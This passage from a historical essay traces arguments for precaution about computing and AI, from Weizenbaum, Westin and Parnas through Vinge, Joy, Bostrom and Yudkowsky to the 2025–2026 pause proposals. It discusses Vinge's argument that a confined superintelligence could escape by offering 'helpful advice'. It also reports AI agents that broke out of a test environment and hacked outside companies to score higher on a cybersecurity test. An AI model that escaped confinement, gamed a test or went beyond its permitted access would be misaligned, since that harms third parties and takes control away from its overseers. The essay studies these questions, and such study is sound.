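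Baran would have allowed these connections, but he wanted engineers to build in safeguards first, such as encrypting sensitive data, having outsiders inspect the programs at random, and making the system detect unusual requests. This advice was much more practical than Weizenbaum's, and people could follow it without agreeing about human dignity. But it would not help if the organisation that owned the computer misused it.

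### From a right to a set of rules

The law professor Alan Westin gave opponents of data banks a clearer idea of what they were defending. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), he defined privacy as the claim of people, groups or institutions to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. By this definition, a person can lose privacy even if nobody discovers anything shameful. A patient does not lose privacy by telling a doctor about an illness, but does if the doctor then tells an employer.

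Westin valued privacy because people need somewhere to relax, think things over and speak frankly to those they trust. He accepted limits on it because people also want company, and the police sometimes need to watch suspects. He suggested that anyone who wanted to carry out surveillance should have to answer five questions: how serious the need is, whether there is another way to meet it, how reliable the method is, whether the people concerned have really consented, and whether anyone can limit and control the surveillance once it starts.

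The first two questions closely resemble Weizenbaum's test for applications with irreversible effects, but Westin expected courts, legislatures and agencies to ask them, rather than leaving them to each scientist's conscience. He also checked whether his fears were coming true. For *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), he and Michael Baker studied 55 organisations that used computers to keep records. They found that most were still collecting the same kinds of information as before and had mainly sped up their old procedures. Westin still thought the danger was real, but he believed the country had a few years to make rules.

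A federal committee wrote some the following year. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, had asked it to study automated records, and Willis Ware, a computer engineer at RAND, was its chairman. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles:

- Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
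- People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how others use it.
- People must be able to prevent an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct a record about themselves.
- Any organisation that keeps such records must make sure they are reliable enough for their purpose and take precautions against misuse.

The committee wanted Congress to enforce the code with penalties, and it opposed turning the Social Security number into a universal identity number. Congress adopted much of the code in the Privacy Act of 1974, but only for federal agencies and with many exceptions. One exception lets an agency disclose a record without consent for a "routine use" it has announced, which considerably weakened the third principle.

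Weizenbaum was a member of this committee. Three years before he published his book, he helped write rules that assumed government computers would go on keeping records about nearly everyone. He evidently saw no conflict between regulating most uses of computers and rejecting a few.

The code works well against secret or inaccurate files, but it does less for someone who objects to an accurate one. A welfare agency could follow all five principles and still demand more information from poor families than anyone would ask of rich ones. Rules about records also depend on someone checking them. The third principle helps only people who know about a new purpose and have time to object to it.

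### Parnas and missile defence

David Parnas, one of the best-known experts on designing large programs, objected to a planned missile defense system on the grounds that it would not work. In March 1983 President Reagan had called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Strategic Defense Initiative began planning a network of sensors and weapons to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. In 1985 its managers invited Parnas to join a panel on the computing the network would need, for $1,000 a day. He resigned in June, soon after the first meeting, and sent them eight short essays explaining why. *American Scientist* published the essays that autumn.

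Parnas had no general objection to military work. He had advised the US Navy for years and had helped redesign the flight software of one of its attack aircraft. He said that his view of the missile shield would be the same even if he agreed with all its political aims. Wiener, by contrast, had refused to help with missiles because he thought it was wrong to build them.

He began his argument by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineered products. A bridge that holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will almost certainly hold fifteen, so an engineer can learn a lot from a few tests. A program may work for ten and twenty but fail for fifteen, because a small change in the input can send it down a different path. Testing every path is impossible. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ combinations of them, and a computer that tested a billion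 of these a second would take about 40 trillion years.

Programmers therefore rely on correcting mistakes after people start to use a program. Parnas argued that this would be impossible for missile defence, for several reasons:

- Nobody could know in advance exactly how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave, so the programmers would have to guess.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war.
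- A battle would be too short for anyone to find an error and correct it.
- The enemy would attack the system itself, so the remaining computers would have to carry on without the ones they had lost.

He did not expect new methods to help enough. Better programming languages remove some mistakes, but not those caused by misunderstanding the problem. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but nobody would know whether the specification was right. He thought that artificial intelligence programs built from rules of thumb were even less predictable than ordinary ones.

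Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the missile shield, though he did not claim that it would certainly fail. He thought this lack of trust was enough to make the shield useless, because the United States would not dare to give up its nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union, unable to be sure that the shield would fail, would build more missiles to overcome it.

The other members of the panel disagreed. They reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into parts that could fight without much central coordination, because engineers could then test each part separately. Other supporters cited the telephone network, an enormous computer system that hardly ever failed. But engineers had been correcting that network every day for years, and it had not been under attack. Dividing the system is a better reply, since one error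 would then do less damage, though every part could still contain the same mistaken guess about Soviet decoys. The government never built the full shield, so neither prediction was tested.

Parnas also wrote about why his colleagues stayed. Several had told him privately that they shared his doubts, but that the government would spend the money anyway and some of it might as well go to good research. He answered that professionals are responsible for their own actions and must make sure they are solving the real problem, not just pleasing whoever pays them.

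### A profession with duties

Müller notes that the Association for Computing Machinery adopted its first guidelines for professional conduct in 1966, more than half a century after American electrical engineers adopted theirs. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had asked how people could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers" in a world that computers had transformed, and in 1968 he demanded a Hippocratic oath for scientists.

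The nuclear arms race turned some programmers into campaigners. In 1981 researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto began the discussions that led to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. They had two recent false alarms to worry about. In November 1979 the American warning system showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed data for a training exercise into the live computers, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused false reports of missiles. Both times officers checked other sensors and found nothing. The group opposed any plan to launch missiles automatically on a warning, because that would remove the people who had caught these errors. This applied Wiener's general worry about machines that act before anyone can correct them to a specific military system.

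The group took up Parnas's case and helped organise a debate at MIT in October 1985. Parnas and Weizenbaum both argued against the missile shield there, but for quite different reasons.

### What would have changed their minds?

Parnas's objection could have been answered by showing that such software was reliable. That gave it an advantage in argument, because even a general who cared nothing for Weizenbaum's idea of the whole person wanted weapons that worked. It was also the narrowest of the objections, since it gave no reason to oppose a smaller system that engineers could test. Parnas had a low opinion of what these programs could do and feared that politicians would rely on them anyway. In terms of the four questions that separate the early writers, he saw a danger because he was a pessimist about capability.

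Critics who argued from rights could accept a perfectly working computer, as long as the law gave people some control over the information it held about them. Westin would have wanted enforceable rules, not just better software, because an efficient data bank can invade privacy more thoroughly than a bad one. Mumford would probably have thought such rules too weak. He objected to the concentration of power, and a government that obeys every rule about its files may still be the only body that can afford to keep them.

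Weizenbaum's objection to the computer psychotherapist was the hardest to answer. Colby could have shown that it was reliable, kept its conversations secret and let the patients own it, and Weizenbaum would still have called it immoral. His argument would therefore apply however much the machines improved, but it also gave Colby no way to prove him wrong. His objection to speech recognition, by contrast, depended on who could afford the machines and whether anyone needed them. Someone who shared his principles could have looked at the evidence thirty years later and decided he was wrong about speech recognition.

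## How did believers in a technological future come to warn about AI?

Believers in a technological future began to warn about AI when they concluded that a single mistake could deprive people of everything they hoped to gain from it. Many of these writers supported or had close ties to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. They expected machines to become far more capable than people, and most hoped this would make life enormously better. Between 1986 and 2008, some of them came to think that safety mattered more than speed in reaching that future.

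### Drexler and the case against stopping

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things atom by atom. They could make almost anything cheaply and repair the human body, but they could also copy themselves. If an assembler took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours. With enough raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust.

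Drexler thought people should steer technology rather than stop it. *Engines of Creation*, Foresight International's review of his book, explains his reasoning. The benefits of technology and the pressure of competition drive people forward, and a fatal error becomes more likely as the pace quickens. Since people cannot slow the pace, they need better foresight to steer. Drexler thought that a country that gave up the research would leave it to its rivals. He proposed sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments and an "active shield" of tiny machines that would protect the biosphere as an immune system protects a body.

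Wiener had also asked people to look ahead, but he had hoped they would hurry less. Drexler thought they would hurry anyway, which made foresight both more necessary and harder. In the late 1980s he started the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology.

### Moravec's heirs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was much less troubled. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated, by scaling up from the retina, that matching a human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. He thought people might then move their minds into machines. Whether or not they did, intelligent robots would eventually go their own way, as grown children do, while humanity faded out like an elderly parent. He thought little would be lost, because the robots could remember almost everything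 about us.

Moravec considered a halt to technological development and rejected it. He argued that a country that stopped would lose to its enemies or its trading partners, and that if the whole world stopped, an asteroid or a new disease would eventually kill everyone. Good had also argued in 1965 that people needed advanced machines to survive, but Moravec was content for the machines to survive in place of people.

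Moravec understood the danger to people. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes at length a passage from his later book *Robot*, in which he compared people to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. He wrote that in a completely free market, robot companies would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Governments could tax the robots and support people in style, perhaps for a long time. Joy accepted this forecast and was horrified by it. He and Moravec mostly disagreed about whether robots could count as our children.

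### Vinge's doubts about confinement

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that someone would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the Singularity because people's models of the world would stop working beyond it. It might come from AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology. Vinge thought Good had understood the intelligence explosion but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, because a machine that intelligent would not be a tool for humans any more than humans are tools for rabbits.

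Vinge thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would, even if every government in the world were terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation give such great economic, military or artistic advantages that laws against them only ensure that "someone else will get them first". This is a good reason to expect a ban in one country to fail. It doesn't show that a ban would fail if all governments were afraid and acted together, because anyone who pursued the technology would then have to evade all of them.

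Vinge was more original on the question of control. Drexler had suggested that people could use a superhuman machine safely by confining it or building rules into it. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoner could think for a year in about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. People could refuse any advice they did not fully understand, but then the machine would be much less useful. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and that competitors would prefer one without them.

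Vinge thought people could neither prevent nor contain the Singularity. He did think small actions could affect how it began, though it might not be clear which ones were right. He suggested working on "intelligence amplification", in which computers extend human abilities. For example, chess tournaments could admit teams of people and computers. He had hoped this approach would be clearly safer than AI, but admitted he could not show that it was. He thought it might create a sinister elite. He also noted that people have evolved to compete in deadly ways, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

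Vinge wrote of his "rampant technological optimism", but said he sometimes thought he would be more comfortable viewing the arrival of superhuman intelligence from a thousand years away instead of twenty. He considered human extinction possible. Even the best outcome worried him, because a mind that lived forever would have to keep growing, and might eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been.

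### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had helped create one of the most widely used versions of the Unix operating system. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil expected people to become nearly immortal by merging with robots, and gave Joy part of his forthcoming book on the subject. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

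Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves and nobody would need rare materials or large factories to make them. A small group with the right knowledge might therefore be able to cause mass destruction. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, so a government could not keep the work inside a national laboratory.

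Joy said he was not a Luddite and that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably. His doubts came largely from a career spent trying to make software reliable. He thought people tended to overestimate their ability to design things. Parnas had drawn on similar experience to argue that a missile shield would be useless because nobody could trust it. Joy feared that robots would work well enough to replace people, but not in the way their designers intended.

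He rejected Drexler's shield because it might itself attack the biosphere. He thought the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, which meant restricting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His best precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. These weapons were hard to create but would then be easy to copy, so the United States was safer without them. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and an oath for scientists, and admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom.

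The precedent shows that a government can give up a dangerous technology, which von Neumann had found hard to imagine. But compliance is hard to verify. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. A company would also find it harder to give up its most profitable product than an army would to give up germ weapons.

### The replies to Joy

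John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid answered Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They thought he had left society out of his forecast. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable until the public began to object, nanotechnology was still mostly theoretical, and robots were far from running a society of their own. They expected laws, markets and public opinion to change these technologies as they developed. This is a fair criticism of anyone who extrapolates from the speed of computer chips to the end of humanity. But public opposition usually begins when somebody raises an alarm, so Joy's essay was an example of the process they described.

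Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real. Joy reports that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. In his replies, Kurzweil argued that giving up whole fields would deprive sick people of cures and would take a totalitarian government to enforce. He also argued that it would drive the work underground, where less responsible people would do it. He pointed to computer viruses, which programmers had kept under control without banning software. Joy had already noted that computer viruses differ from the technologies he feared, because at worst they disable a machine or a network.

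Kurzweil supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, meaning a ban on certain devices, such as replicators that can survive in the wild. Joy would have gone further and also restricted the knowledge needed to make them.

Other replies were less friendly. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), first published on the website of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on the subject. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, argues that blocking research would make the world more dangerous. They expected that a ban would fail, and that until it did, it would mainly hold back the responsible people who would have built defences.

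### Bostrom and the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for a policy that would still work if some people evaded bans. He discussed his ideas with Joy and presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in 2001. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25 percent.

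His definition of existential disaster covers more than extinction. It includes a world government that permanently stopped technological progress, because people would never become what they could have been. On this view, giving up too much technology for too long is itself dangerous.

Bostrom agreed with Joy's critics that nobody could fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology, and that a single violation could be fatal if it involved self-replicating machines. But he thought people could affect how fast different technologies developed and in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, he wanted researchers to have vaccines and sensors ready before anyone could easily make a new plague. Von Neumann had dismissed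 attempts to separate useful from harmful science because the separation would not last, but Bostrom's policy needs it to last only until the defence is ready.

It can still be hard to tell which research is protective. Bostrom mentions Australian scientists who wanted to control pest mice with a contraceptive virus but accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

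Superintelligence was the hardest technology to place in the order. Bostrom warned that a badly programmed one might turn the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who had asked. Yet he wanted it early, because he thought people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and a superintelligence could help them survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. But if people could use ten more years to learn how to program the machine properly, and this reduced the danger from AI by more than the delay increased other dangers, Bostrom's own principle would favour waiting.

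### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated what it costs to delay the technological future. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and supposed that an advanced civilization could run human minds on computers powered by its stars:

- The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, and each might power 10⁴² computer operations a second, which makes 10⁵⁵ in all.
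- A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the computers could run 10³⁸ minds at once.
- If a life lasts a century, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives. That is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹.

Even if the inhabitants had to be biological, with 10 billion around an average star, a one-second delay would lose more than 10 trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, despite this seemingly overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can cause or prevent last for years or decades. If people could live among the stars for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of that time, while an existential disaster would lose all of it. Raising the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent is worth a delay of 10 million years. Raising it from 50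 to 51 percent is worth almost 20 million, because one point is a larger share of a smaller chance. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one in a hundred million.

The number of lives per second does not affect this comparison, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from disaster equally. A reader who finds 10³⁸ absurd can use a much smaller number and get the same answer, as long as the future is very long.

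The moral assumptions matter more. Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, that it is good to create additional happy people, and that their happiness adds up without limit and counts as much in a billion years as it does today. He allowed that these assumptions could be relaxed somewhat, for example by discounting the future a little. Doing so may still leave the loss from delay enormous, but it can completely change how much delay is worth accepting for safety. If people value each year 1 percent less than the year before, a one-year delay loses about 1 percent of the future's value. A one-percentage-point gain in safety is then worth about one year of delay, rather than 10 million years, if success is otherwise nearly certain.

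Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which people have no general duty to bring additional people into existence. Extinction would then cost each of the 6 billion people alive perhaps 40 years of life, a loss he put in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. But if there is even a 1 percent chance that advanced technology could let some of them live for billions of years, they have far more to lose. They also have a reason to hurry, because they might die of old age first. About 55 million people died each year, a little under 1 percent of the population. If those who survived until the technology arrived would gain these lifespans and everyone else would miss them, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of disaster by roughly one percentage point.

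Good had put an enormous value on the ultraintelligent machine and argued for building it early. Bostrom put a far larger value on the technological future and gave that value as a reason for caution, which was new. Wiener had asked people to be careful because he doubted that invention by itself would make life better, and Weizenbaum because he thought some uses of computers were degrading. Bostrom's argument is strongest for someone with no such doubts, since the better the future could be, the more would be lost in a disaster.

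By this argument, permanently banning a technology would lose nearly as much as extinction, while a ten-year pause would lose only a tiny fraction of the future. The argument doesn't show that going slowly is safer, which people have to establish separately for each technology. Later writers have mostly remembered the half of the argument about safety. EA Forum's *astronomical waste* notes that people who use the phrase now usually mean the loss from failing to settle the universe rather than the loss from settling it late.

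### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first put reaching the Singularity quickly above everything else. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he recalled coming across Vinge's idea in a library book and knowing at once that he would devote his life to it. A few months later, at 17, he published an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay to a mailing list in a message titled *Sites*, and gave its interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In a later version of the essay, he complained that 150,000 people were dying every day. Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity in *The Plan to Singularity*, and the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000.

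By the following year he had made safe design a condition. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) separated the question of how to create a mind from whether it would be benevolent. Alignment Forum's summary of the work, *Creating Friendly AI*, lists what a system would need before there was even a remote possibility that it would improve itself very rapidly. It would have to be able to keep discovering what friendliness required and to correct its programmers' mistakes, including those in its most basic goals. If the programmers had fallen behind, they could ask it to wait while they caught up, but as with Good's docile machine, this safeguard works only if the machine is already cooperative.

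Yudkowsky did not want the government to enforce any of this. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and calls his neglect of politics a fundamental error. Yudkowsky was relying on the most advanced projects to have the most capable researchers. But a researcher who is good at making a machine powerful may not be good at making it safe, and Yudkowsky had recently been rather careless about safety.

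Eliezer Yudkowsky explained his change of mind in a series of blog posts in 2008. He had grown up among people who loved technology and thought those who feared it were usually wrong. As a teenager he was good at refuting bad arguments that AI was dangerous, and he took this as evidence that it was safe. He also believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Around 2002 he began to think of an AI as a process that steers the world towards some outcome, which could be almost anything. Greater intelligence would make it better at reaching that outcome, whether or not the outcome was good. He realised that if his original plan for building AI had worked, it might have killed everyone.

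These posts are recollections, and they probably make the change look tidier than it was. By his own account, he had spent a couple of years adding safeguards to the old plan without admitting that its reasoning was wrong. He never became less confident about what machines would be able to do. In 2008 he still wanted someone, preferably his own institute, to build a superintelligence once somebody had worked out how to give it the right goals.

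## How do today's arguments for precaution about AI compare with the early ones?

Most people who called for precaution about AI in 2025 and 2026 expected it to do a great deal of good, which puts them closer to Wiener than to Ellul or Mumford. But Wiener only asked people to use new discoveries less hastily, while many recent writers want to delay or ban the discoveries themselves. Recent writers can also cite machines that attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, which no early writer could do.

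### The precautionary principle

Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen, even if that means giving up some benefits. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the idea its most ambitious defence in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that technology had given people power over the future of their species, but that they could not predict its effects well, so they should pay more attention to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. He thought people had the right to gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humankind.

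Governments adopted a much weaker version at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They may still consider what those measures cost.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to the stronger versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a rule forbidding anything that might cause serious harm usually forbids inaction too, since inaction also carries risk. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until it is certainly safe protects people from side effects, but some patients the drug would have saved may die. Sunstein thought the principle seemed to give guidance only because people noticed some risks and overlooked others.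 He accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes, under which people who cannot estimate the probabilities may make reasonable sacrifices to avoid the worst outcome.

### Two calls for a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but no leading laboratory did. According to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, some supposed signatories denied any involvement.

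Yudkowsky, who had once wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, asked for much more in September 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, so they grow it more than they design it.
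2. A system that performs well in training may end up pursuing something else. Natural selection favoured people who liked energy-rich food, for example, and many of their descendants now enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy.
3. A superintelligence with odd goals would have no use for people and would win any conflict with them.
4. Engineers can try out their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. The first real test would come with a system that could, and nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

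The last step resembles Parnas's argument that nobody could test the missile shield realistically before a war. The second step shows that training can produce goals nobody intended, but it doesn't show that nearly all such goals would be fatal, which the conclusion requires.

Neither author is against technology in general. Yudkowsky still has most of the hopes he had for it when he was young, and both men have suggested that biotechnology might one day produce people clever enough to solve the problem. But they want a worldwide treaty that bans superintelligence, puts large collections of AI chips under supervision and restricts research that would reduce the number of chips needed. As a last resort, they would have governments bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Like the relinquishment Joy wanted, this covers knowledge as well as machines, but it gives up only one technology in order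 to keep nearly all the others.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It begins with the hope that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) lists the harms they feared, including mass unemployment and the loss of freedom, dignity and human control. The AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000 signatures.

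The signatories wanted to keep AI tools and give up superintelligence. But companies make better tools by improving the same general systems that might become superintelligent, so the dangerous system may be the next version of the useful one. Von Neumann's doubt that useful technology could be separated from harmful technology applies especially strongly here. The second condition would keep the ban in place even if every expert thought superintelligence was safe. The signatories evidently saw the ban as a public choice, as Weizenbaum had come to see limits on computing by 1978.

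### A letter from inside the companies

The next appeal came from people building the systems. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing more and more of its AI development to AI. If this went far enough, it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor without human help. Good had predicted the same process in 1965. Anthropic called it "not inevitable", but thought it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some critics doubted this.

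In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, as saying it might be necessary to pace AI development so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

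A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, contains the full text. The signatories began by saying that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", but that this was not guaranteed. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

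The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described the signatories as asking for the ability to slow down, though they did not yet ask anyone to do so. It also noted that they disagreed with each other. One OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight any pause that threatened to last forever. Another, Micah Carroll, thought countries might soon want a joint slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Many senior people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and the head of Anthropic, but most employees did not. By one count, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind.

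Soares thought the letter was too soft. He objected most strongly to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because AI also has the potential to kill everyone. He wrote that if engineers disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed at once, and a joint statement about better commutes would not look good. His objection resembles Wiener's complaint about people who treated the fact of progress as proof of its value. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the criticism but found it too harsh, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

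Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* divides the letter's argument into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. The third claim depends less on the first than it may seem. An option to slow down is worth having even if companies may never fully automate AI research, as long as it is not too burdensome and people do not use it at the wrong time.

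### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also disliked "doomerism", which he thought had often used the language of religion or science fiction. By September he wanted to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) began with the benefits of AI. His father had died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and he had survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believed AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

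Amodei had changed his mind about speed because AI was now helping to build the next AI, and because the agents in July had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Those agents had done little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian countries.

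Amodei explained what he would do with the time, which most early writers had not. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* lists four priorities:

- running AI systems more carefully, with better monitoring and closed test environments
- keeping their behaviour safe as they become more capable
- finding out what happens inside them
- testing them in ways they cannot evade

He thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little sense in the pause that people proposed in 2023, because the systems of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

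This is a reasonable argument for waiting until there is something to study. But it leaves only a fairly short period in which to slow down, when the machines are dangerous enough to learn from but not yet too dangerous to control. Amodei thought that period had begun, and he had to hope that laws and agreements could be in place before it ended.

He gave more detail on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what developers and governments do. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits were great and he believed people could build it safely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles he proposed for a law:

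- Companies should assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers should examine the models, and regulators should be able to block those with unacceptable risks.
- Every frontier company should admit embedded evaluators.
- For the first 60 to 90 days, a company should not use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
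- Regulators should stop models from passing certain thresholds of capability unless safety has improved to match.

Weizenbaum left it to each scientist to judge which applications to rule out. Amodei gave that job to a qualified government agency, which is an improvement, but he did not suggest values for the thresholds. Those values will probably be the hardest part to agree on.

### Too little, or a marketing ploy?

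Anthropic also acted alone, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and promising to wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) described as flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

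Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14-day wait was almost worthless. He had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After reading the new essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models might follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would add only 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wanted in law would add 360 to 540 days over the same six generations, much closer to Amodei's extra year or two. On these figures, most of the safety would have to come from a law that did not yet exist.

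Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead had a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz criticized Amodei's attitude to progress. In thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that Amodei always felt obliged to open with AI's great potential, and that Amodei asserted more than argued that all would go well if everyone did their jobs.

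Some readers doubted Amodei's motives because Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions one reading of the September essay as a marketing ploy. A leading company could gain from rules that its rivals find expensive. But Amodei's argument about the July agents does not depend on what he earns, any more than Samuel's argument about machines depended on his job at IBM.

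### The case against slowing down

In September, President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explained that Trump saw AI mainly as a contest with China and wanted as little regulation as possible. He therefore thought a slowdown would help China, but the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American hegemony.

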